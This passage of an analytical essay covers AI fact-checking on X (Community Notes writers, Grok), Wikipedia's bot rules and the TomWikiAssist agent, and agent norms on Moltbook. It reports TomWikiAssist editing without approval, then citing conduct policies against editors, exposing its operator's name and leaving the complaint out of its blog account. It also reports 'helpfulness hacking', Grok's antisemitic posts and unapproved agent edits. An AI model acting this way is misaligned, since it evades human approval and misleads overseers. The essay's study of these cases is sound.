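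The share of visible notes written by AI grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. Over the seven months to March 2026, all AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of notes and 13.9 percent of visible ones, according to the R Street Institute.

A small minority also dominated when people wrote the notes. Indicator reported earlier that in 2024 the top 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes and the top 7.5 percent wrote half. But with more than 30,000 people writing notes each month, 7.5 percent is still thousands of people, who are unlikely to have the same blind spots.

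### Is human rating enough?

Raters decide which notes appear, and a dominant writer that loses their approval also loses its quota. Supporters of the arrangement can therefore argue that it doesn't matter who writes most of the notes, but raters have limited time and can only choose among notes that somebody has proposed.

When X announced AI writers, Indicator pointed out that many notes already received too few ratings for a decision. The shortage continued in June 2026, when 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs to appear.

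X's answer is to make its own writer economical. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of visible notes while using only 22 percent of contributors' ratings. It does this by using other models to predict what raters will think:

- One model selects posts that are likely to end up with a helpful note. It passes only 17 percent of posts in the largest feed.
- Others reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like, or that resemble recent failures.
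- Another watches the ratings arrive and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This answers the worry about overload well, but it shifts some decisions from people to models. In the largest feed, the selection model discards about a quarter of the posts that ended up with a human-written note. People can still write notes on those posts, but if human writers lose interest, such posts may go without notes even though nobody voted for that outcome.

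One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained on what raters had previously found helpful. This training should make the notes clearer and less partisan, but it could also teach the model to sound neutral and well sourced when it is wrong, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". Raters have some reason to approve a note that others seem likely to find helpful, because approving one that others judge unhelpful may count against them, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

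Most evidence that notes are accurate predates AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They judge the Community Writer by ratings, speed, views and coverage, without independently checking its notes. In the field evaluation, critical raters called the model's notes incorrect about as often as they did human notes. This is mildly reassuring, but raters would not have tagged errors they failed to notice. It would be much more informative for someone independent of X to check a random sample of visible notes against the evidence.

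X generally replies that people remain in charge and like the AI-written notes. Keith Coleman, the company's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of these notes on the site. Miller and colleagues, who all work for X, add that the Community Writer is open source, uses the same public interface as any other AI writer and faces the same quotas. By September 2026, the daily number of visible notes had risen 86 percent since AI writers arrived.

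They also say that AI and human writers complement each other. Among posts with a visible note, 30 percent had no AI proposal and 42 percent had no human one. The company takes the 42 percent as a sign that people saw the agent's note and felt no need to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have noticed the post, or may have stopped writing because the agent usually writes a note first. R Street Institute found that human output held steady up to March 2026, which is evidence against agents driving people away. The Community Writer has grown a great deal since then, so human output needs to be measured again.

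Raters can block proposed notes, and most do not appear. This veto protects readers from notes that annoy one side, but it does much less when a note is missing or contains an error that both sides find convincing.

In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback tended to improve the notes, most of all when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Grok often adopted factual corrections and extra context, but rarely subjective judgments about policy.

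Contributors therefore have more influence over the text, but the model decides which suggestions to use. Collaborative notes also became visible less often than notes by people or agents alone. De and colleagues say a major reason is a shortage of human participation. Rewriting makes the shortage worse because each new version counts as a new note and needs its own ratings.

### Asking Grok

Grok became available in X's public threads in March 2025. Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message users sent it over the next six months. People who send this message usually want Grok to fact-check someone else's post, although some tag it only to mock the author.

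In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18 percent of them, asked for other information in 37 percent, and sought an opinion or support in a debate in 12.5 percent. Most users asked Grok only once. The answers were public but rarely reached many people besides the person who asked, whereas a Community Note appears to everyone who sees the post.

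Grok covers far more posts than Community Notes and works much faster. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent had a visible Community Note when the researchers checked months later. Grok's median answer took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question, by which time much of the post's audience may already have seen it.

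Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent true. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half the posts that people doubted enough to check were accurate.

The drawback of this speed is that nobody reviews Grok's answers before they appear. Users also get little help in checking them, since only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. R Street found that every AI-written Community Note in its data included a link, which X effectively requires.

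### When the operator changes the instructions

Grok's operator, xAI, can change how the bot answers everybody at once by editing its instructions. This went badly wrong twice in 2025. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, which it then started publishing.

In July, after the company had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologised, and blamed an update that had made the bot too likely to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. That month, Alex Mahadevan, a media literacy educator at the Poynter Institute, complained in Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* that users were relying on a tool that had promoted racist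 conspiracy theories.

Both failures were easy to notice. An instruction that made Grok slightly more lenient towards one politician would be much harder to spot, because each user sees only a few answers. Publishing the instructions helps, but it can't reveal biases the model acquired in training. A user who disagrees can argue with Grok in the thread, but only the company can change the rules it follows.

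X could also change the rules of Community Notes, for example by raising the threshold. But the ratings and the scoring code are public, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm and look for the effect, as several of the studies above did. Outsiders have no comparable record from which to reconstruct why Grok gave a particular answer.

### How accurate Grok is, and who believes it

Early reports on Grok's fact-checking were unfavorable. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, examined the chatbot's answers in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that the bot gave inaccurate and contradictory responses about the conflict. Wars are an especially hard test because fake footage spreads before reliable reporting exists, and they are also when people most want a quick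 answer.

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, covers about 1.7 million requests made to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 percent of the time. A later version of the research, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9 percent agreement for Grok and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers.

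These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. They suggest that many of the posts were hard to classify, and that on such posts Grok disagreed with a given professional only slightly more often than another professional would. They don't show how often Grok was wrong about posts with a clear answer. The Grok models tested date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model recheck a sample of posts from early 2026. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, so this agreement is only modest evidence that Grok's verdicts were accurate.

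In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Among people who asked the chatbots for verdicts, Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity.

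This is a serious weakness for Grok, because an arbiter works best when the losing side accepts its decisions. It also fits the evidence from Facebook that people accept moderation decisions mostly when they agree with them. The split seems to depend on Grok's name and reputation, since naming Perplexity didn't have the same effect, so a company may find it hard to fix the problem by making the answers more accurate. Community Notes addresses the problem more directly by withholding a correction until people from both sides have approved it, but as a result most corrections never appear.

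It isn't clear whether Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research linking the chatbots' arrival to lower use of the notes. Bobek and colleagues found that the two systems mostly dealt with different posts, and that asking Grok a question did not predict whether corrections would follow. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and the number of people writing notes was already falling in 2025.

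The two systems are also becoming less separate. Questions to Grok help determine which posts AI writers see, and versions of Grok now write most of the visible notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6 percent of human notes also cited one of Grok's answers as a source. A fault in Grok could therefore affect both systems, though raters could still stop the faulty notes.

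## Wikipedia: vandalism bots, and an agent that cited the rules against human editors

Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots undo an edit within seconds and people check afterwards, whereas on X, volunteers rate an AI-written note before the public sees it. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) traces these bots to 2006, when vandals were inserting the name of the cartoon character Squidward into articles across the site. An administrator called Tawker responded with a program that matched simple text patterns and undid the edits.

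The English-language Wikipedia has had automated enforcement for twenty years, long enough for researchers to study its effect on the community. In March 2026, an unauthorised agent cited the site's conduct rules against human editors.

### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's volunteers write its rules as well as its articles. Wikipedia's bot policy prohibits bots that lack approval, and any administrator may block one without further discussion. Approval normally goes like this:

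1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, posts a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and shows that the community wants it done.
2. Other editors comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, usually allows a short trial.
3. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
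4. The group approves or declines the task.

Approval covers only the task in the request, and an entirely new task usually needs a new request. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) describe a bot operator who was on their 32nd. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without a licence can get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to run anybody over.

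Each bot has its own labelled account, and the account's page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator has to repair any damage the bot causes and answer questions promptly and politely. The bot's account should not answer them, so a person who objects to an edit is supposed to reach another person. Anyone can also undo the edit, because Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of every page.

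The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, since a misspelling might be part of a quotation. Bots that remove vandalism are an exception, provided the community has agreed in advance to a rate of false positives, meaning innocent edits that the bot removes by mistake.

### How ClueBot NG judges an edit

ClueBot NG is the best-known of these bots. By 2012 it was reversing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds, according to Halfaker and colleagues. It isn't a language model, and it can only revert an edit or leave it alone. *User:ClueBot NG*, its Wikipedia user page, explains how it decides.

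Volunteers first label a large set of past edits as vandalism or constructive. From these, the software calculates how strongly each word and two-word phrase is associated with vandalism. A word common in constructive edits lowers the score. A small neural network then combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1.

The bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. People choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of constructive edits that the bot may wrongly classify as vandalism, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. At a limit of 0.25 percent, the bot caught about 55 percent of vandalism. Its operators later lowered the limit to 0.1 percent, at which it catches about 40 percent.

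If 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, the bot would catch 200 of them at the stricter setting and wrongly flag about 10 of the 9,500 constructive edits. At the looser setting, it would catch 275 and wrongly flag about 24. The looser setting would wrongly flag roughly one more constructive edit for every five additional acts of vandalism it catches, and calculation alone can't determine whether that is worth it.

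Editors argued about this during the bot's trial in November 2010. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one editor posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reversed. A developer replied that such errors were essentially inevitable, and that people had generally accepted the 0.25 percent rate in exchange for eliminating over half of all vandalism.

A last set of filters prevents some mistakes. The bot does not revert users who are on a whitelist or who have many edits and few warnings. It also normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so if someone restores a good edit, it usually stays. These filters are sensible, but they mean that the remaining mistakes fall mostly on newcomers, who are the least likely to know that they can restore an edit.

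The bot went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that the overall time taken to revert bad edits almost doubled. People and other programs eventually repaired the damage that the bot would have caught, but far more slowly, so the bot's main contribution was speed. Speed matters on a site with so many readers because any of them may see vandalism before it is removed. The bot also spares volunteers a lot of tedious work.

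### Newcomers who meant well

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the community's defences against vandalism were driving away well-meaning people. To test this, they had to rule out the possibility that newcomers had become worse.

They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia editors then judged each newcomer's first editing session without seeing the date. They sorted the newcomers into vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying to help but failing, and people who made valuable contributions. The study treats the last two groups as desirable.

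The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent a year later, then held roughly steady. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session tripled, from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and never recovered.

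Bots and software tools accounted for none of the reverts that desirable newcomers received in 2006, but for 40 percent by 2010. More of these reverts came from tools that help a person reject edits quickly than from bots. One such tool, Huggle, shows its user a queue of suspicious edits and lets them approve or reject each with a click.

The tools also changed what happened after a revert. A well-known essay on Wikipedia advises editors to make changes boldly, revert changes they dislike, and then discuss the disagreement. When newcomers tried to start a discussion, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary website, replied 53 percent of the time on average, and users of Huggle only 7 percent. None of the major bots could reply, yet 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with one.

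A person made the decision in Huggle, but that didn't guarantee anyone an answer. The tool was built for speed, and its users mostly skipped the discussion that the community recommended. An agent built on a language model could at least reply to everyone, but that might not satisfy the newcomers, many of whom presumably wanted somebody who could change the decision.

### How much the reverts explain

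Halfaker and colleagues conclude that the community's reaction to its own growth at least partly caused the decline. Their main evidence is a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to the odds of staying when the others are held constant. Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, reverts and deletions were each associated with lower odds of staying, and the odds were much lower after a revert made with a bot or tool than after one made by hand.

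For a newcomer who would otherwise have a 25 percent chance of staying, the model's coefficients imply that a manual revert lowers that chance to about 17 percent, and a revert by a bot or tool lowers it to about 2 percent. But the additional effect of the software is very uncertain (p=0.047). Its 95 percent confidence interval allows a chance of staying from under 1 percent to more than 16 percent, and the upper end is almost the same as after a manual revert. The estimate of this effect is much more precise in a separate sample of 100,000 newcomers, where the software roughly halves the odds of staying. That sample, however, includes vandals who never meant to stay, and bots are especially likely to catch them.

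The reverts weren't random either. Even among well-meaning people, those who made the clumsiest edits were probably both more likely to be reverted and less committed to begin with. ClueBot NG's outages in 2011 might have offered a better test, since newcomers who arrived during them dealt only with people and other tools, but Geiger and Halfaker used the outages to study the repair of bad edits.

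Going by the published figures, first-session reverts could directly explain at most a quarter of the drop in the share of newcomers who stayed. Even if no reverted newcomer had ever come back, the rise in reverts from 6.1 to 18.2 percent would have lowered that share from 25.6 to about 22 percent, but it fell to 11.7. The rest of the drop could come from deleted articles, unfriendly messages, later rejections, or causes unrelated to enforcement. These percentages are rough, because each half-year's sample contained only about 80 desirable newcomers.

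The regression also supports this, since the odds of staying fell from year to year even after it accounted for reverts and deletions. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, shows that other large language editions went through a similar rise and decline. Their communities may have made the same mistakes as the English one, or projects like this may tend to shrink once the early enthusiasm has passed.

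However, other researchers repeated the tests they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, a separate site, and again found that newcomers whose contributions were rejected were less likely to stay and that rules became entrenched over time. Rejection therefore seems to discourage well-meaning newcomers. The evidence that rejection by software discourages them more is weaker, and the data fall well short of showing that bots caused Wikipedia's decline.

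Wikipedia has tried to improve newcomers' first experiences. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, where new editors can get help and support from experienced ones. Wikipedia also introduced a process in which reviewers check newcomers' draft articles before publication. It was meant to help newcomers succeed, but researchers found that it apparently made them less productive. People ran that process, which is a further reason not to blame bots for everything.

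### Rules that became harder to change

The same study examined whether newer editors could still influence the rules. Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing rules in 2005. Editors made 217 proposals that year and adopted 27, or 12 percent. In 2006 they made 348 and adopted 24. The number of proposals then fell every year, to 16 in 2011, while the acceptance rate stayed around 7.5 percent.

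Existing rules also became harder to edit. Across about 120,000 contributions to pages that set out norms, the chance of rejection rose over the years, and newer editors had their contributions rejected more often than senior ones. Editors turned instead to writing non-binding essays, which anyone can publish. They wrote 69 in 2005 and at least 185 in every year after 2006.

Halfaker and colleagues call this calcification. It resembles a mild form of value lock-in, but some of it may be harmless. A young community needs many rules at once, and by 2007 most of the obvious ones existed. Editors may also have good reason to resist changes to a rule that thousands of people rely on.

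The study suggests how bots could make rules harder to change, though it didn't test this either. If an essay recommends discussion but the most convenient tool makes discussion easy to skip, the tool will probably influence editors more than the essay does. Members who want to change that norm then have to persuade the tool's developer as well as one another. Software isn't always the obstacle, since ClueBot NG's operators lowered its error limit by changing a setting.

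### An agent without a licence

The account TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created articles on Constitutional AI, scalable oversight, and Long Bets, a project for wagers about the distant future. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the account claimed to check its citations against databases such as Crossref, an index of scholarly publications, and editors initially accepted some of its changes.

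The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged the problem on March 6. The agent then admitted that it was an AI. It ran on Anthropic's Claude, using OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. It disclosed this on its user page and took responsibility for the accuracy of its work.

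*Being Flagged* (2026), an early and conciliatory post on the agent's blog, called the editor's suspicion correct as a default, given how often chatbots invent citations. But the agent had not been approved as a bot, and Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. An administrator blocked the account.

Blocked users can usually still post on their own talk pages, where editors exchange messages. A few days later, the administrator who had imposed the block asked there what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named the person who supposedly ran it. It then posted a complaint about "conduct concerns", which cited three of Wikipedia's policies:

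- **Civility:** an editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot.
- **Harassment:** an editor had used a technical countermeasure to stop it from taking part in the discussion.
- **Personal attacks:** editors had asked who its operator was, which it described as an attack on a private individual.

Because the agent was blocked, it could not file the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators deal with misconduct. It asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it, but instead lost access to its own talk page.

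In *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated March 12, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair but objected to the questions that followed. The agent argued that Wikipedia's procedures assume somebody who can be reasoned with, "who has standing, who persists across sessions", and conceded that an agent doesn't fit this description well. The Wikipedian points out that the post left out the conduct complaint. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

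### Who was complaining?

It isn't clear how much of this the agent did on its own. In its blog post, the agent claimed that its operator had set a general direction and that it had picked the articles and published them without review. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, told the news site 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He considered the ban an overreaction.

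He also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). One editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code during the dispute. Neither fact establishes whether Jacobs prompted the conduct complaint or the model produced it unprompted from policies it had learned or looked up.

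Some editors wondered whether the agent was really a person pretending to be one. Another replied that Wikipedia would have to respond the same way in either case. That is probably right about the block, since both would be filling the site with text that nobody had approved. Whether the account was run by a person matters more for the complaint, because a person could have been insulted.

The case also showed how much Wikipedia's system depends on operators coming forward. The approval process can make an honest operator answerable for a bot, but it can't identify one who never applies. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and never explained itself. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) recounts that in October the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported unapproved edits by agents it believed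 OpenAI had operated. The edits weren't on pages that general readers see.

### The guideline of March 2026

On March 20, two weeks after editors flagged TomWikiAssist, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors approved it by 40 votes to 2, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The earlier guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, dated only from November and covered only new articles.

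There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help with translation if they know both languages well enough to catch its mistakes. The guideline concerns the writing of articles, so it does not apply to ClueBot NG.

Supporters gave different reasons for the guideline. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried about scale, and told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The guideline itself focuses on quality, stating that model-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, made a similar point in June, saying that newer models invent things less often but that the problem is still "very,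 very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

The editor Barkeep49 gave a different kind of reason, which is that Wikipedians care about their encyclopedia being written by people. Objections based on quality will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, and careful agents with human reviewers could eventually overcome them. But better models wouldn't weaken a preference for human authorship, and may strengthen it if Wikipedia becomes one of the few large reference works that people still write.

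The vote is also some evidence against the idea that Wikipedia's rules have become hard to change. Its editors almost unanimously replaced a four-month-old guideline with a much stricter one. They could do so quickly because most of them already agreed and the change restricted outsiders. The proposals that failed after 2005 may have had neither advantage. The forty-odd people who took part are a tiny share of the site's editors, though anyone could have joined the discussion.

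### Can an agent invoke a community's rules?

Someone has standing in a community if they can bring a complaint that the others ought to consider. TomWikiAssist claimed standing by quoting the rules. There is a serious case for letting an agent do this, though most people will find it absurd.

A report of abuse can be accurate whether a person or a bot makes it. Anyone can check the page for the abuse, which may put off human readers even if its target was a machine. Wikipedia has long accepted help from software in enforcing its rules. Around 2011, bots made about half of all edits to the page where people report vandals to administrators. Since Wikipedia lets programs report schoolchildren for vandalism, it would be odd to disregard a program's report because it accuses an experienced editor of abuse.

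Ignoring complaints from suspected agents would also harm people. Editors identify AI mostly by its style, and they will sometimes be wrong, particularly about people who write formally or in a second language. If the civility policy doesn't protect suspected agents, it won't protect people mistaken for them. And whatever an agent's own status, its operator may be a private individual with a real interest in keeping strangers out of their life.

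The case against letting agents make complaints starts with how little they risk by doing so. A human member who accuses someone of breaking a rule can expect others to examine the accuser's own conduct, and could lose reputation if the accusation is frivolous. If an agent's account is blocked, its operator can open a new one, and the agent may have no record of the dispute in its next session. Neumann and colleagues object to models as moderators because models cannot be held accountable for their decisions, and this objection applies equally to models as complainants.

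Complaints also take up volunteers' time. An agent can write a well-organised complaint with policy citations in seconds, and several people may then spend an evening on it. A single operator could run a hundred agents that support one another's complaints, and in a community that decides things by discussion, they could effectively control the outcome. Civility rules exist largely to keep people willing to contribute, but volunteers who have to argue with software that can keep replying indefinitely may well leave.

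Wikipedia had already adopted a compromise for other debates. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a rule under which editors may close a discussion if the person who opened it wasn't willing to put their ideas in their own words, and reopen it once that person does. If a similar rule applied to complaints, an agent could point out a problem, but a person would have to take it up and would have something to lose if the complaint was baseless. TomWikiAssist in effect asked for this when it requested that an uninvolved editor file its complaint.

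An editor who had taken up the complaint would have found that its three charges varied in strength. The civility charge had some merit, since the insult added nothing to the case for a block. The harassment charge was weak, because the agent had no permission to edit and the policy lets administrators stop unapproved bots summarily.

The charge about the operator's identity was partly right. The bot policy requires an operator's Wikipedia account to be easy to find, so editors could ask for it. But the policy doesn't require a legal name or an employer, and the agent claimed in its blog post that one editor asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. The agent had itself disclosed a name for the operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. If so, the agent committed the most serious breach of its operator's privacy, and Wikipedia's rules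 offered no obvious way to decide who should be held responsible.

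## Moltbook: what agents do when other agents break the rules

TomWikiAssist took its dispute with Wikipedia's editors to Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment, vote and form communities called submolts, while humans may only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 after building it in a few days with his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Meta agreed to buy it in March, Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta told users they could stay for now, though the newsletter FutureParty expected this to be temporary. The site was still running in April, when *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) put its membership at more than 200,000 verified agents.

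Moltbook has little moderation. Clawd Clawderberg is the administrator and introduces new members to the site's policies, WBUR (2026) reports. Before a post or comment becomes visible, the agent has to solve an arithmetic problem disguised with stray symbols, and the site suspends accounts that fail ten times. The test is meant to keep humans out, but 10a Labs (2026) notes in *When Agents Talk* that a person can solve it or have a model do so. 10a Labs used a model to classify 228,684 early posts, and it labelled 18 percent of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, a category 10a Labs concedes may be too broad. About 1.5 percent of all posts were labelled malicious, including scams and attempts to steal login details.

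Few of these agents are official moderators, so their objections to one another are some evidence of how agents enforce norms unprompted. Moltbook also offers evidence of how agents respond to correction, which matters to any forum shared by humans and agents.

### Posting formats and complaints about spam

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in about a million posts made by 148,000 agents during the site's first month. For each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, they used software to group posts with similar meanings. They then gave a language model the ten most typical posts from each group and asked whether these clearly followed a norm specific to that submolt. The model found at least one such norm in 130 of the 189 submolts.

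The instructions to the model defined a norm as a structured format for posts, such as opening with a required tag or listing an item's name, price and condition in that order. This definition excluded rules of conduct, so the model would have missed the recovery forum's norm against giving instructions.

Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgments against posts about mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook. These posts contain a line of code that a text search can detect. When the model labelled a group's norm as token trading, nearly all the posts in that group contained the code, and in other groups almost none did. The check shows that the model can recognise a rigid format, which is the easy case. Token posts qualified as a norm, however, so the count of 130 submolts could include some just because traders had flooded them.

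Token posts made up 57 percent of all posts in the data, and 96 percent of those on February 9. To see how agents reacted, Feng and colleagues excluded 29 submolts devoted to cryptocurrency and similar subjects, which left 160. Token posts had invaded 47 of these. Agents discussed the token posts in 30 of the invaded submolts and complained about them in 21. They also discussed token posts in 60 submolts that had not been invaded, and complained in 30. One agent protested that every other post was spam and that there was no actual conversation.

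Feng and colleagues suggest that agents were enforcing norms across community boundaries. A simpler explanation is that the spam was in everybody's feed. An agent that reads new posts from the whole site will see the spam wherever it usually posts, and one agent complained about its own feed. The 50 percent figure also leaves out submolts that never mentioned the tokens. When those are included, agents complained in 27 percent of the submolts that weren't invaded and 45 percent of those that were. Only about a third of the posts that discussed the tokens were complaints.

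Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied posts in which agents give one another instructions. These posts are more dangerous because an agent that follows a bad instruction may damage its owner's computer. Manik and Wang detected instructions and responses with keyword lists instead of a model. A post counted as an instruction if it contained a word or phrase like "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4 percent of the 39,026 posts did. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of the replies to instructions than of the replies to other posts, and toxic replies were rare for both.

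Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but their results include neither its size nor a statistical test. The keywords could also produce a difference without any enforcement. Suppose one agent writes "you should never install unknown software" and another replies "yes, very risky". The keyword lists would probably count an instruction and a rebuke, although the two agents agree. A model that read both messages could recognize the agreement, so it would classify such replies better than a list of words.

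Agents on Moltbook evidently do produce complaints and warnings. Neither study examined whether the agents they criticised took any notice.

### Do agents respond to correction?

*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, first released in April 2026) compared five submolts with five subreddits on similar subjects, such as philosophy and building computers. The Reddit comments dated from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find challenges, which are replies disputing an earlier comment. They then checked whether the challenged commenter returned and made a repair, meaning a clarification, a correction or supporting evidence.

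| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| A longer exchange developed | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| The author returned, the exchange continued and the author made a real repair | 34.4% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.4 judged whether a repair was real. The Moltbook figure in the last row represents 4 out of 1,005 cases. Agents often made a proper repair when they returned, but only about a dozen returned.

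The size of the gap is uncertain because the list of phrases used to find challenges was less accurate on Moltbook. When a model rechecked the results, it confirmed only 22 percent of the challenges on Moltbook, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Correcting for this lowers the reply rate on Reddit from 33 times the rate on Moltbook to about 11 times. The measured repair rate also depended on which model judged the replies. On Reddit, GPT-5.4 found real repairs after 47 percent of challenges, including some by people other than the challenged author, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them after 22 percent. On Moltbook, both models found them after fewer than 3 percent.

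The Reddit figures partly reflect ordinary conversation. Compared with other replies at a similar depth in the same thread, a challenge made the original author only 6 percentage points more likely to return. People on Reddit often return to a thread anyway, while agents on Moltbook rarely do, whether or not somebody has criticised them.

The study also counted only challenges to comments. In the Moltbook communities it covered, about 94 percent of comments respond directly to a post, so it may have missed most of the criticism. Agents might be better at answering criticism of their posts than of their comments.

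Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four models to find out whether agents can't repair their mistakes or just don't see the criticism. They varied whether the model could see the criticism, whether it received a notification and whether it could take more than one turn. Seeing the criticism helped every model. GPT-5.4 used the language of repair in 40.9 percent of cases when it saw the criticism and 7.8 percent when it saw no text. An uncritical comment of the same length on a related topic did no better than no text. Notifications helped three of the four models.

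This suggests that much of the problem lies in how people deploy the agents. It is weaker evidence that agents would correct themselves well, because "you're right" counts as repair language, and a model may agree with criticism whether or not it is sound.

A moderator who publicly corrects an agent in a mixed forum may therefore get no response because the agent never reads the correction. The forum could require operators to have their agents read and answer replies. Agents can answer criticism, as TomWikiAssist did at length on Wikipedia.

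### Norms that come from configuration files

An agent running on OpenClaw starts each session by reading text files on its operator's machine. SOUL.md describes its personality and values, AGENTS.md gives its operating rules, HEARTBEAT.md sets out what to do on each visit to the site, and MEMORY.md stores information from earlier sessions. 10a Labs argues that these files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which subjects it takes up.

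The files can also determine whether an agent enforces anything. The default SOUL.md includes instructions that the agent is allowed to disagree and shouldn't be a sycophant. Wilson and colleagues used HEARTBEAT.md to instruct their agents to find three interesting posts, comment, and reply to comments on the agents' own posts. The file included a general instruction to check notifications but didn't mention replies to comments the agents had left elsewhere. Agents with similar instructions could easily miss the kind of challenge that Zhang and colleagues counted.

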